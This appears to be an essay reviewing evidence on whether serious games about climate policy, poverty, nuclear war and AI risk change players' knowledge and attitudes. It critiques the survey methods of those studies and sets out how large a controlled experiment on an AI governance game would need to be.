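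The 2020 paper by Rooney-Varga and colleagues is the exception, though only for one session, with business students at MIT in 2014. Sixty people played, and 30 returned surveys that could be matched. Only 16 students answered the question about a carbon price both times, and their average support rose from 3.38 to 3.63 on a scale with a maximum of 4. If they could choose only whole numbers, the published figures fit a single pattern, in which four students moved up one point and the other twelve did not change their answers. Support for ending government subsidies to fossil fuel companies rose from 3.21 to 3.61 among 28 students, which is a firmer result. Support for regulating methane and other gases rose from 3.66 to 3.83, but a change of that size could easily be chance. Support for more efficient vehicles stayed at 3.97, since almost everyone had chosen the maximum before the game.

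These results are weak evidence that a game makes people accept restrictions. Ending a subsidy takes money from companies but doesn't forbid them anything. The carbon price in the question was "revenue-neutral", meaning the government would not keep the proceeds as extra income, which makes it easier to accept than an ordinary tax. The students had also supported most of the measures from the start, so their answers are little evidence of how opponents would react.

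One item in the same survey comes closer to the trade-off between freedom and safety. Students rated their agreement with letting individuals choose whether to reduce their own emissions, instead of having a climate policy that affects everyone. The 30 students mostly rejected this voluntary approach before they played, and their agreement fell further afterwards, from 2.00 to 1.57 on a five-point scale. This is a small result from one classroom, but a survey for an AI game could use a similar question about whether companies should decide for themselves when to delay a dangerous system or whether a law should bind them all.

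The other four sessions in the 2020 paper involved students in Massachusetts, Florida and Germany. Across all five, players became more worried about climate change and somewhat less confident that new technologies would solve it. The share who thought people were the main cause of climate change stayed at 72 per cent. The paper suggests that there may have been little change left to detect because so many players already held this belief, but more than a quarter did not. In World Climate, the equivalent share had started at about the same level and risen by 11 percentage points. Two games from the same designers, with similar materials and partly similar players, can evidently have different effects on the same belief, so results from either are weak evidence of what a game about AI would do.

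### Leaders, and the two-thirds who did not answer

The designers of governance games mostly want to influence people with power, but students are easier to survey. *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers*, by Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues (2026), covers 949 participants in 37 sessions. They included members of Congress, mayors, foreign service officers, and executives in energy, technology and finance, according to UMass Lowell (2026). Some sessions were full role-plays, while in others a facilitator led the group through the En-ROADS model without assigning roles. The results therefore reflect the model and the discussion around it as much as the game.

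The researchers asked participants which climate policies would have a large effect. After the game, participants were better at recognising that carbon pricing, methane cuts and efficient buildings do a great deal, and that tree planting and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, though popular, do little to reduce emissions in the near term. Climate change also mattered more to them personally, and they felt more able to help solve it. Results were similar online and in person.

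This is useful for a legislator to know, and it is relevant to restrictive policies because the measures that look weak in the model are often those that require the least from voters. But the reported results cover knowledge, feelings and intended actions, not support for the policies.

About 32 per cent of the participants answered both surveys. Suppose that those respondents moved up by half a point on some scale. If the others did not move, the average change among all participants would be 0.32 × 0.5, or 0.16 of a point. If the others reacted as the respondents did, it would be 0.5. If the session annoyed them and they moved down by about a quarter of a point, it would be roughly zero. The survey results alone don't show which case is true, and more sessions would not help if two-thirds of the participants still left no usable answers.

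People skip surveys for many reasons, and a mayor who leaves early for another meeting may have been as impressed as anyone. The older World Climate data offer some evidence that enthusiasts weren't the only players who filled in the forms. If they had been, sessions with few usable surveys should have shown larger gains than sessions with many, but Rooney-Varga and colleagues found no significant difference. However, players who completed both surveys had more education and a stronger intention to act before the game than those who completed only the first. The share of players with usable surveys was 12 per cent in a session for 200 people in Miami and 92 per cent in a session for 24 in Boston.

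Selection also happens earlier, when people decide whether to come. In the World Climate study, 44 per cent of the players sampled had to take part because the game belonged to a course unrelated to climate change. Their gains were similar to those of the volunteers. Including compulsory players is one of the study's best features, and organisers of AI games could do the same by running sessions in ordinary courses on business or public administration. The effective altruism conferences that hosted some games of Intelligence Rising draw a highly selected audience.

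For leaders, the average may not be the most important number, because one executive who redirects a large fund could have more effect than hundreds of students who resolve to walk to class. The researchers also interviewed 42 participants, most of whom said they had taken or were planning some action related to climate change. Some described cutting their personal emissions, and others described changes in their organisations, such as a shift in investments or an internal carbon price (a charge that a company applies to its own emissions when it makes decisions). Unlike a feeling of urgency, changes in an organisation leave records that a researcher can check. But the summary of the interviews counts plans together with actions, and the 42 people interviewed were less than 5 per cent of those who attended.

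### The wish to please

Players may be polite to an enthusiastic host in their survey answers as well as in conversation. In World Climate, players could easily see the aim, because the organisers set a temperature target and then asked them how worried they were. Members of the project team ran 29 of the 39 sessions. The researchers promised confidentiality and told students that their answers could not affect their marks. This gave students one less reason to flatter the researchers, but they could still have answered out of politeness.

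Politeness can affect answers to some survey questions more than others. After the game, 95 per cent of respondents said that their motivation to address climate change had risen a lot, risen a little or stayed high. This question asks players to judge the game's effect on themselves, so there is no earlier answer to compare with, and grateful players can easily be generous. Politeness has much less effect on answers to the question about how carbon dioxide builds up. A third of players got it right before the game and half did afterwards, so some did learn, but half still got it wrong even though the facilitator had often just explained it.

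On almost every measure, players gained about as much with teachers who had learned to run the game online as they did with the project team. If players had given higher answers out of politeness to the team, the gains should have been larger in the sessions its members led. Hope was the exception, rising more in the team's sessions. Experienced facilitators may be better at ending a session on an encouraging note, or players may have wanted to look encouraged.

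The first survey can also affect answers to the second. Someone who has just answered questions about rising seas and heatwaves knows what to listen for during the briefing. Rooney-Varga and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and suggest that a future study give the first survey to only a random half of the players.

The evaluators also have an interest in the results. Andrew Jones, a co-author of all these papers, is the executive director of Climate Interactive, which distributes the games. An outside evaluation firm took part in the research, and the World Climate team published its full data, so others can rerun the analysis. No AI game has yet been nearly this open. There is still an incentive to summarise the results favourably. In the 2018 paper, the researchers were careful to say that they had measured only what players intended to do, but Climate Interactive's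 *New Study* (2025) carried the headline that interactive simulations "Drive Real-World Action".

ZSI's *exploring role playing as a tool for climate change engagement*, which comes from outside this group, reports a less encouraging result. After a climate role-play, students showed no significant overall change in their willingness to join in activism, their belief in collective action or their wider beliefs about climate change. Students who enjoyed the discussion were more likely to express a strong belief that climate change is real. Enjoyment may have made them more receptive, or students who already believed in climate change may have enjoyed the discussion more.

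### Six months later

*Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action*, by Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025), addresses the most obvious weakness of earlier studies, which had questioned players no later than a few days after the game. Among 1,246 players of the Climate Action Simulation, gains in knowledge and engagement lasted for six months. The gains did not depend on players' social background or political values. Many players also said the game had led them to act on climate change.

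A survey six months after a game is a demanding test of what players learned. The mood of the game can easily influence the answers they give as soon as it ends, but that mood will have gone six months later. If players still know which policies work best, they have learned it properly.

Support for a policy may not last as well as knowledge. Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, showed short videos to some of the 2,688 Americans in a survey experiment. The videos explained a carbon tax that returns its revenue equally to everyone, corrected mistaken ideas about how many other people favour climate action, or did both. Support for the tax rose at first, then faded over several months. A game might have a more lasting effect, since negotiating for three hours takes more effort than watching a video. But the surveys of players mostly don't measure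 whether support for a policy lasts, and lasting knowledge is not enough to show that it does.

Players' reports of what they did after the game are harder to interpret. Someone who insulates their attic four months later may credit the game, though a large heating bill may also have prompted the work. The players easiest to reach after six months are probably those who are still interested, and they have the most to report. A longer gap between surveys also leaves more time for outside events to affect the answers. Public opinion on climate change shifts little in two days, but six months can bring a heatwave, an election or a jump in fuel prices. In a study of an AI game, six months of news about new models could have the same effect.

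## Experiments that compare players with people who did not play

A control group solves much of this problem because people who did not play live through the same six months of news. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to the game or to something else, ask everyone the same questions, and attribute only the difference between the groups to the game. Random assignment matters because people who choose to play differ from those who don't in ways that no questionnaire fully captures.

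In *Experiencing poverty in an online simulation* (Hernández-Ramos, Bachen and Raphael, 2019), 96 students at a Catholic university in the western United States played Spent, a free browser game about living in poverty. Afterwards they were a little less inclined to blame poverty on the poor, and a little more inclined to blame low wages, bad schools and prejudice. Each shift was about half a point on a scale from 4 to 20. Another 97 students spent the same fifteen minutes on a quiz game, and at the end the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure. Without this comparison, Spent would have looked like a modest success. It may still have had a small effect, but the experiment could not confirm it.

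What the comparison group does also matters. *A Generative AI Driven Interactive Narrative Serious Game for Stress Relief* (2026) reports a fourteen-day trial in which stress followed a more favourable course in students who played the game than in students who did nothing. The paper acknowledges that this design can't isolate the contribution of the AI-driven game, and calls for a comparison with an ordinary game or a conventional digital tool. People who are given attention, information and a reason to think about a subject for three hours will probably change some of their answers, with or without a game. An organiser who has a ministry's staff for an afternoon needs to know whether a game would do more than a lecture, readings or a discussion of the same length.

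### What experimenters have tried with AI

There seems to be no published experiment that compares players of a game about AI catastrophe with people who did not play. The 43 recorded games of Intelligence Rising had no comparison group. *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025), a smaller study of a party game about the quirks of AI image generators, had none either. Thirty adults played online in groups of three for an hour, and before and after playing they answered questions about how such systems behave.

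*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares groups that all played the game. Paid volunteers recruited online each ran a company in a two-player technology race and could see their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The experimenters set the maximum risk of a private setback at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They added the 10 per cent version later, so it wasn't part of the original comparison. The design can show how people race at different levels of risk, but without a group that didn't play, it can't show whether racing changes what people think about AI. SIGNAL has the same limit.

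The most closely related recent work on distant risks does not involve a game. In the experiments reported in *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system on personalised what-if stories about the consequences of policy. The stories made the risks feel closer, but their effect on attitudes was "not as dependable". The link between feeling close to a risk and changing one's attitude was about 1.5 times as strong for satellites as for science funding, possibly because opinions on science funding were already firmer. Science funding had received about thirty times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it.

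If that explanation is right, the same game could have different effects in different years. Few people had a settled opinion about advanced AI when the Cambridge researchers released their Civilization mod in 2018. Many more do now, and a game may be less likely to change their minds. A game about an obscure danger, such as an engineered pathogen, might be more persuasive.

### Nuclear war on a screen and in the newspaper

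The closest controlled test of a game about extreme risk used Defcon, a commercial strategy game in which nuclear war is unavoidable. The player looks at a dark blue map, as if in a bunker, and positions missile silos, radar and submarines while the alert level counts down. Missiles then move across the map towards cities. Each hit produces a silent white flash and a death toll in the millions, and a woman is occasionally heard crying. The winner is the player who kills the most people with the fewest losses. Sicart, who had criticised theories of persuasive rules for lacking data, had suggested that Defcon might make players reflect on nuclear war.

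In *Education from inside the bunker*, Waddington, Thomas and colleagues randomly assigned 141 students at a large North American university either to play Defcon for 60 to 75 minutes (68 students) or to read recent news articles about nuclear warfare for 45 minutes (73 students). Everyone rated their agreement with twelve statements beforehand and with reworded versions immediately afterwards. Total scores could range from 12 to 60, with higher scores meaning more negative views of nuclear war. The readers' average rose from 35.9 to 39.6, and the players' from 35.8 to 38.7.

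Waddington and colleagues report that the readers' larger gain was statistically significant, but their test statistic does not support this. F(1,126) = 2.04 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16, not the 0.03 they state. They also found significant changes on ten of the twelve statements among readers and on six among players, which is suggestive but doesn't test whether the groups differed. The safest conclusion is that an hour of Defcon was no more effective than 45 minutes with a folder of newspaper articles, and may have been slightly less effective.

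A control group also helps when a survey's wording changes. Agreement with the statement "I worry a lot about nuclear war" fell in both groups, and fell more among people who had just read fifteen articles about the danger. Reading may have reassured them, but the second version of the statement may also have been harder to agree with. A survey of players alone could not separate a change in worry from the effect of the new wording. Because both groups answered the same new wording, the comparison between them is still fair.

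The groups differed significantly on two statements. Readers came to think a nuclear war within ten years was more likely (from 2.92 to 3.15 on a five-point scale), while players came to think it was slightly less likely (from 2.88 to 2.76). Players also became a little more pessimistic about surviving such a war, while readers became a little less pessimistic. Waddington and colleagues suggest that the game showed players how complete the destruction would be, which led them to assume that governments would prevent it.

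There is only weak evidence that the game made the disaster seem both worse and less probable, which would be an awkward result for anyone who wants a game to raise concern about extinction. If the twelve statements were independent and the game had no real effect, chance alone would produce at least two significant differences about 12 per cent of the time. The researchers also questioned people only once after play, so nobody knows whether either change lasted a week.

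Defcon seems to have had less effect on frequent gamers. Scores rose by half a point among the 27 players who gamed most often and by about four and a half among less frequent gamers. Among frequent gamers who read the articles, scores rose by three and a half. These groups are small, but the results should worry designers who hope to reach people through hobby games, because their audience may be the people a game affects least.

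The researchers also interviewed twenty players, many of whom had found the game eerie or upsetting. One objected to its detachment, because the player controls other people's lives without being at risk. Others found it dull or said that it was only a game. Waddington and colleagues reasonably take the interviews as evidence that Defcon had a substantial effect on many players. But they interviewed nobody who had read the articles, and some of those students may have been just as disturbed.

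### A card game about the Arctic

EcoChains: Arctic Crisis is a card game in which each player looks after part of the Arctic food web. Species need prey, and some also need sea ice. A polar bear requires three ice cards. When carbon pollution melts the ice, the player must move the bear to another player's food web or lose it. Players can restore ice with cards that represent measures such as alternative energy.

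*"Stickier" learning through gameplay* (2021) compares the game with a three-page illustrated article that covers the same material. Researchers randomly assigned 41 adults from the Boston area, 21 to the game and 20 to the article. Immediately afterwards, the groups did about equally well when asked to list Arctic species they had discovered. Four weeks later, the players most often named plankton and algae, which they had learned about from the game, while the readers most often named polar bears and seals, which they had already known about.

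Attitudes to climate change did not differ between the groups. Across both groups, the share who thought that climate change was happening and mostly caused by people rose from 73 to 85 per cent over the four weeks. Without the readers for comparison, an organiser might have credited the game with that rise. Attitudes also had little room to improve, since everyone already believed that the climate was changing and nobody identified as a Republican.

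The comparison favoured the game in two ways. Players watched a six-minute video and then played for 40 minutes, while readers had 20 minutes with the article, so the extra time may account for some of the difference in memory. The recruitment flyer had also invited people to help develop a new educational game. Those given an article instead may have been disappointed, which may help explain why they were less willing to recommend it to friends.

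A companion paper, *Impact of gameplay vs. reading on mental models of social-ecological systems*, reports a different result from a different measure. Its 41 participants drew maps of how the parts of the Arctic system affect one another, before and after playing the game or reading the article. Both groups improved, but the readers' overall gains were about twice the players'. A card game may help people remember a few vivid facts, while an article may give them a fuller picture of how those facts connect. The fuller picture is probably more important for technology governance, because a player who remembers that a treaty collapsed still needs to understand why.

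Larger reviews are more encouraging about knowledge. *"Stickier" learning* cites a 2013 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Wouters and colleagues, which found that serious games improved learning and retention. People learned more when they played in groups, over several sessions and alongside other teaching. Waddington and colleagues describe the results of a 2012 meta-analysis as mixed. Neither finding is strong evidence about attitudes or behaviour, since someone can learn how a policy works without liking it more.

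Pooled results can also mislead if journals mainly publish positive findings. Suppose a game's true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and each study has 20 people per group. A study that small has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding a significant effect, and the measured difference must be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, more than three times the true effect. A meta-analysis of only the significant studies would therefore greatly overstate the game's effect.

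### One poverty game, five experiments

Researchers have tested Spent, a game about poverty, more often than any game about catastrophe. An advertising agency made it in 2011 for a charity in Durham, North Carolina, to increase sympathy for the poor. The player is an unemployed single parent with $1,000 who must find work and housing and get through a month without running out of money. The player faces a choice each day, such as whether to repair a broken-down car and fall behind on the rent, or take the bus and lose the job for arriving late too often.

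Roussos and Dovidio (2016), in *Playing below the poverty line*, suspected that such a game could work against its makers' purpose. Players make decisions and see the results, so they feel in control. If they assume that poor people have the same control, poverty begins to look like the result of bad choices. People tend to have less sympathy for misfortunes they think the sufferer could have avoided, and to be less willing to pay for help. The game might therefore arouse both sympathy and blame, and these could cancel each other out.

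They recruited 227 American adults online for their first experiment. Some played Spent for about eleven minutes, some watched a recording of another person playing it, and the rest played a game about preparing for natural disasters. The Spent players felt more sympathy than the disaster-game players, but were not significantly warmer towards the poor or more supportive of anti-poverty policies. Those who only watched Spent were significantly warmer and more supportive than the disaster-game players, and were also less likely to think that poor people control their own situation.

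The apparent advantage of watching over playing needs some caution. Players felt more in control of events than watchers, as Roussos and Dovidio expected, but they did not see poverty as more controllable than the control group did. The gap in warmth between watchers and players was only about two points on a 50-point scale. The researchers had also excluded everyone who watched one of the four recordings. They did so because it was much shorter than the others and had produced less sympathy and less change, so the exclusion makes watching look better.

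The evidence for a backfire comes from a second experiment with 47 students. They answered questions about meritocracy, the belief that people get ahead through effort and ability, and at least a week later played either Spent or a game about recycling in Cairo. Among students with little faith in meritocracy, those who played Spent saw poverty as more controllable than those who played the recycling game, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and were less warm towards the poor. Students who believed strongly in meritocracy did not change significantly. This pattern fits the theory, since a game implying that the poor control their fate should have less effect on people who already think so. But 47 students is a very small sample for a finding about a subgroup, and the meritocracy questions had low internal consistency.

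Results differ across experiments with the same game. Piff and Wiwad (2020) had 164 people play either Spent or a computer version of Monopoly for about ten minutes. The Spent players attributed poverty much more to circumstances (by 0.78 standard deviations) and less to the failings of the poor. They were also less tolerant of inequality, but no more supportive of redistribution. In another experiment, Piff and Wiwad found effects on support for inequality 155 days after play, a far longer follow-up than in most studies of games.

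Monopoly is a questionable comparison because its players try to bankrupt one another, which might make inequality seem more natural for a while. If so, part of the difference between the groups came from playing Monopoly. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues may have had the opposite problem. Their control group played Free Rice, which donates rice to hungry people for each correct answer and might have left its players in a helpful mood.

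That may explain why Spent players expressed more support for a higher minimum wage than Free Rice players but were less likely to sign a real petition for one. Spent players scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a combined scale of support for a higher minimum wage, paid sick leave and food aid. But when the researchers invited everyone to sign the petition, only 23 per cent of Spent players did so, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Spent players also gave slightly more of their payment to charity, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

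The largest study, *The effect of a persuasive social impact game on affective learning* (Ruggiero, 2015), collected data from 5,139 pupils in 200 classes across four American states. Some classes played Spent, some did a reading and others did neither. The game did not change attitudes towards homeless people immediately, but three weeks later the players were more positive than both other groups. Ruggiero calls this a sleeper effect, although scores in all three groups had fallen since the end of the lesson, so the game seems to have slowed a decline. Ruggiero matched similar classes instead of assigning them at random, so some unmeasured difference between the classes could also explain the result.

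| Experiment | Comparison | People | Beliefs and attitudes | Support for policies | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roussos and Dovidio, first | Disaster game, or watching Spent | 227 adults | No clear change from playing; warmer after watching | No clear change from playing; higher after watching | Same day |
| Roussos and Dovidio, second | Recycling game | 47 students | More blame, only among those who doubted meritocracy | Not measured | Same day |
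| Ruggiero | Reading, or neither | 5,139 pupils | More positive towards homeless people | Not reported | Three weeks |
| Hernández-Ramos and colleagues | Quiz game | 193 students | No difference in blame | Higher, but fewer signed a petition | Same day |
| Piff and Wiwad, Monopoly experiment | Monopoly | 164 people | Less blame | No clear change on redistribution | Same day |

Ten or fifteen minutes of Spent can seem useless, helpful or harmful depending on who plays, what the comparison group does and which question the researchers ask, so these studies don't show that the game usually backfires. Only Ruggiero compared the game with a reading, the comparison a teacher would most want.

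Games can have lasting effects on attitudes. Kardos and co-authors tested an online game in Hungary in which players take the perspective of Roma people, who face widespread hostility there. Young adults who played it were markedly less prejudiced afterwards than those who played an unrelated game. The difference was half as large as the gap between voters of the far-right and centre-right parties, and it lasted at least a month. Fewer players also intended to vote for the far right. But the comparison group received no information about the Roma, so a good article or film might have worked as well.

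### Could a winnable game about extinction mislead?

None of these experiments tested a game about human extinction, so applying their results to such games is inference. A player of the Civilization mod can save humanity by building enough safety centres, and a player of *AI Governance Strategy Builder* can try packages of policies until one works. Either player might conclude that a sensible person in charge could manage the real danger, just as a Spent player might conclude that a sensible person could escape poverty.

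Spent is an imperfect parallel for games about AI. In Spent, the player takes the role of the person who suffers, so players who overestimate their control end up blaming the victim. In most games about AI, the player is a president or an executive, who does have some control over what happens and may fairly be blamed for a disaster. The more likely mistake in these games is to overestimate how much one leader can do, or to assume that a treaty that held for two hours of play would hold for decades.

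There is some evidence that players become more optimistic. Researchers at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin studied Keep Cool, a board game about climate politics, with more than 200 German students. After playing, the students felt more personally responsible, had more confidence in politics and were more optimistic about international cooperation. The study compared answers before and after play, so it can't rule out other causes. The optimism could also be justified, because someone who believes nothing can be done may need a reason to think otherwise. Defcon's players became slightly less worried about the likelihood of war, even though war is certain in the game, so making a game impossible to win would not necessarily prevent complacency.

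Winning does not seem to have caused the harm in Spent. In the first experiment, 45 per cent of players reached the end of the month. They showed slightly more sympathy and support for anti-poverty policies than those who ran out of money, though neither difference was significant. Roussos and Dovidio suggest that players who lasted longer learned more about poverty. If the theory is right, the harm comes from feeling in control, whether or not the player wins. A role-play with rivals who refuse, cheat and interfere may therefore be safer than a single-player game in which every order takes effect.

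Organisers could test this cheaply by inviting twice as many people as they have seats and drawing lots to decide who plays and who watches. Everyone would see the same treaty succeed or fail, but only the players would have chosen it. If the players then rated the real danger as easier to control than the watchers did, the worry would be justified.

### What a decisive test would need

The main obstacle is the number of people. Suppose the game's advantage over a lecture is 0.2 standard deviations, a small but useful effect. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each arm of the experiment is about

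n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

For d = 0.2, that gives 392 people per arm, or 784 in total. The calculation assumes that people's answers are independent, which is untrue in a group game. Ten people who have the same facilitator and watch the same alliance collapse tend to leave with similar opinions. The intra-group correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between groups. The required number of people rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9.

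| Difference to detect | People per arm, if independent | People per arm, in groups of ten | Sessions per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 745 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 331 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 119 | 12 |

Running 75 games and 75 lectures would take a lot of work. If the designers of Intelligence Rising had paired each of their 43 games with a lecture for a similar group of ten, they could have detected a difference of about 0.26. The correlation may also be higher than 0.1 when colleagues play together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that existing groups arranged 38 of the 43 games for their own members, and that word-of-mouth recruitment kept the players socially clustered. With a correlation of 0.2, each arm would need about 110 sessions instead of 75.

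Missing answers further raise the number of sessions needed. If only 42 per cent of people return usable surveys, as in the World Climate study, a group of ten yields about four respondents, and each arm needs about 123 sessions. Asking questions before the session as well can reduce that number. If people's earlier answers correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, and account equally well for differences between groups, researchers need roughly half as many sessions.

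Larger groups wouldn't reduce the number of participants needed. With 40 people in a room and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same session, each arm needs about 1,920 people, though only about 48 sessions. Short computer games avoid much of the problem because people can play alone. Brückmann, El-Ajou and Stadelmann-Steffen put a full game about energy into a large survey of the Swiss population in *When citizens and researchers learn from a serious game*. A similar survey could test a solo game about AI on people who would never volunteer for a workshop, but its results might not apply to a four-hour negotiation.

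People who do not play should attend a session that lasts as long as the game, covers the same facts, ends with a discussion and has an equally capable host. Several facilitators should run each kind of session, because the results may otherwise reflect only the effect of one facilitator. Volunteers should agree to attend before they know which session they will get, and researchers should count everyone they assigned, including those who leave. If the least interested people leave a dull lecture and are not counted, the lecture could seem more persuasive than it was.

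The questions should measure knowledge, perceived probability, perceived severity and support for policies separately, since Defcon players' estimates of how likely and how deadly a war would be moved in opposite directions. They should also include each policy's drawbacks. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues, for example, told students that a higher minimum wage would probably raise some prices. Researchers surveying people about AI could explain that a licensing law would delay useful products and let inspectors read a company's confidential research. They could test whether opinions lead to action by giving participants a real choice, such as whether to write to a legislator, and check whether those opinions last by repeating the survey after six months.

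Even a large increase in support for stricter controls would not show that players had become better at judging when controls are needed. Researchers could test this better by describing several technologies to participants, some very dangerous and some nearly harmless, and asking what restrictions each deserves. A game that improved players' judgement would increase their support for restricting only the dangerous technologies, whereas one that merely frightened them would increase it for all of them.
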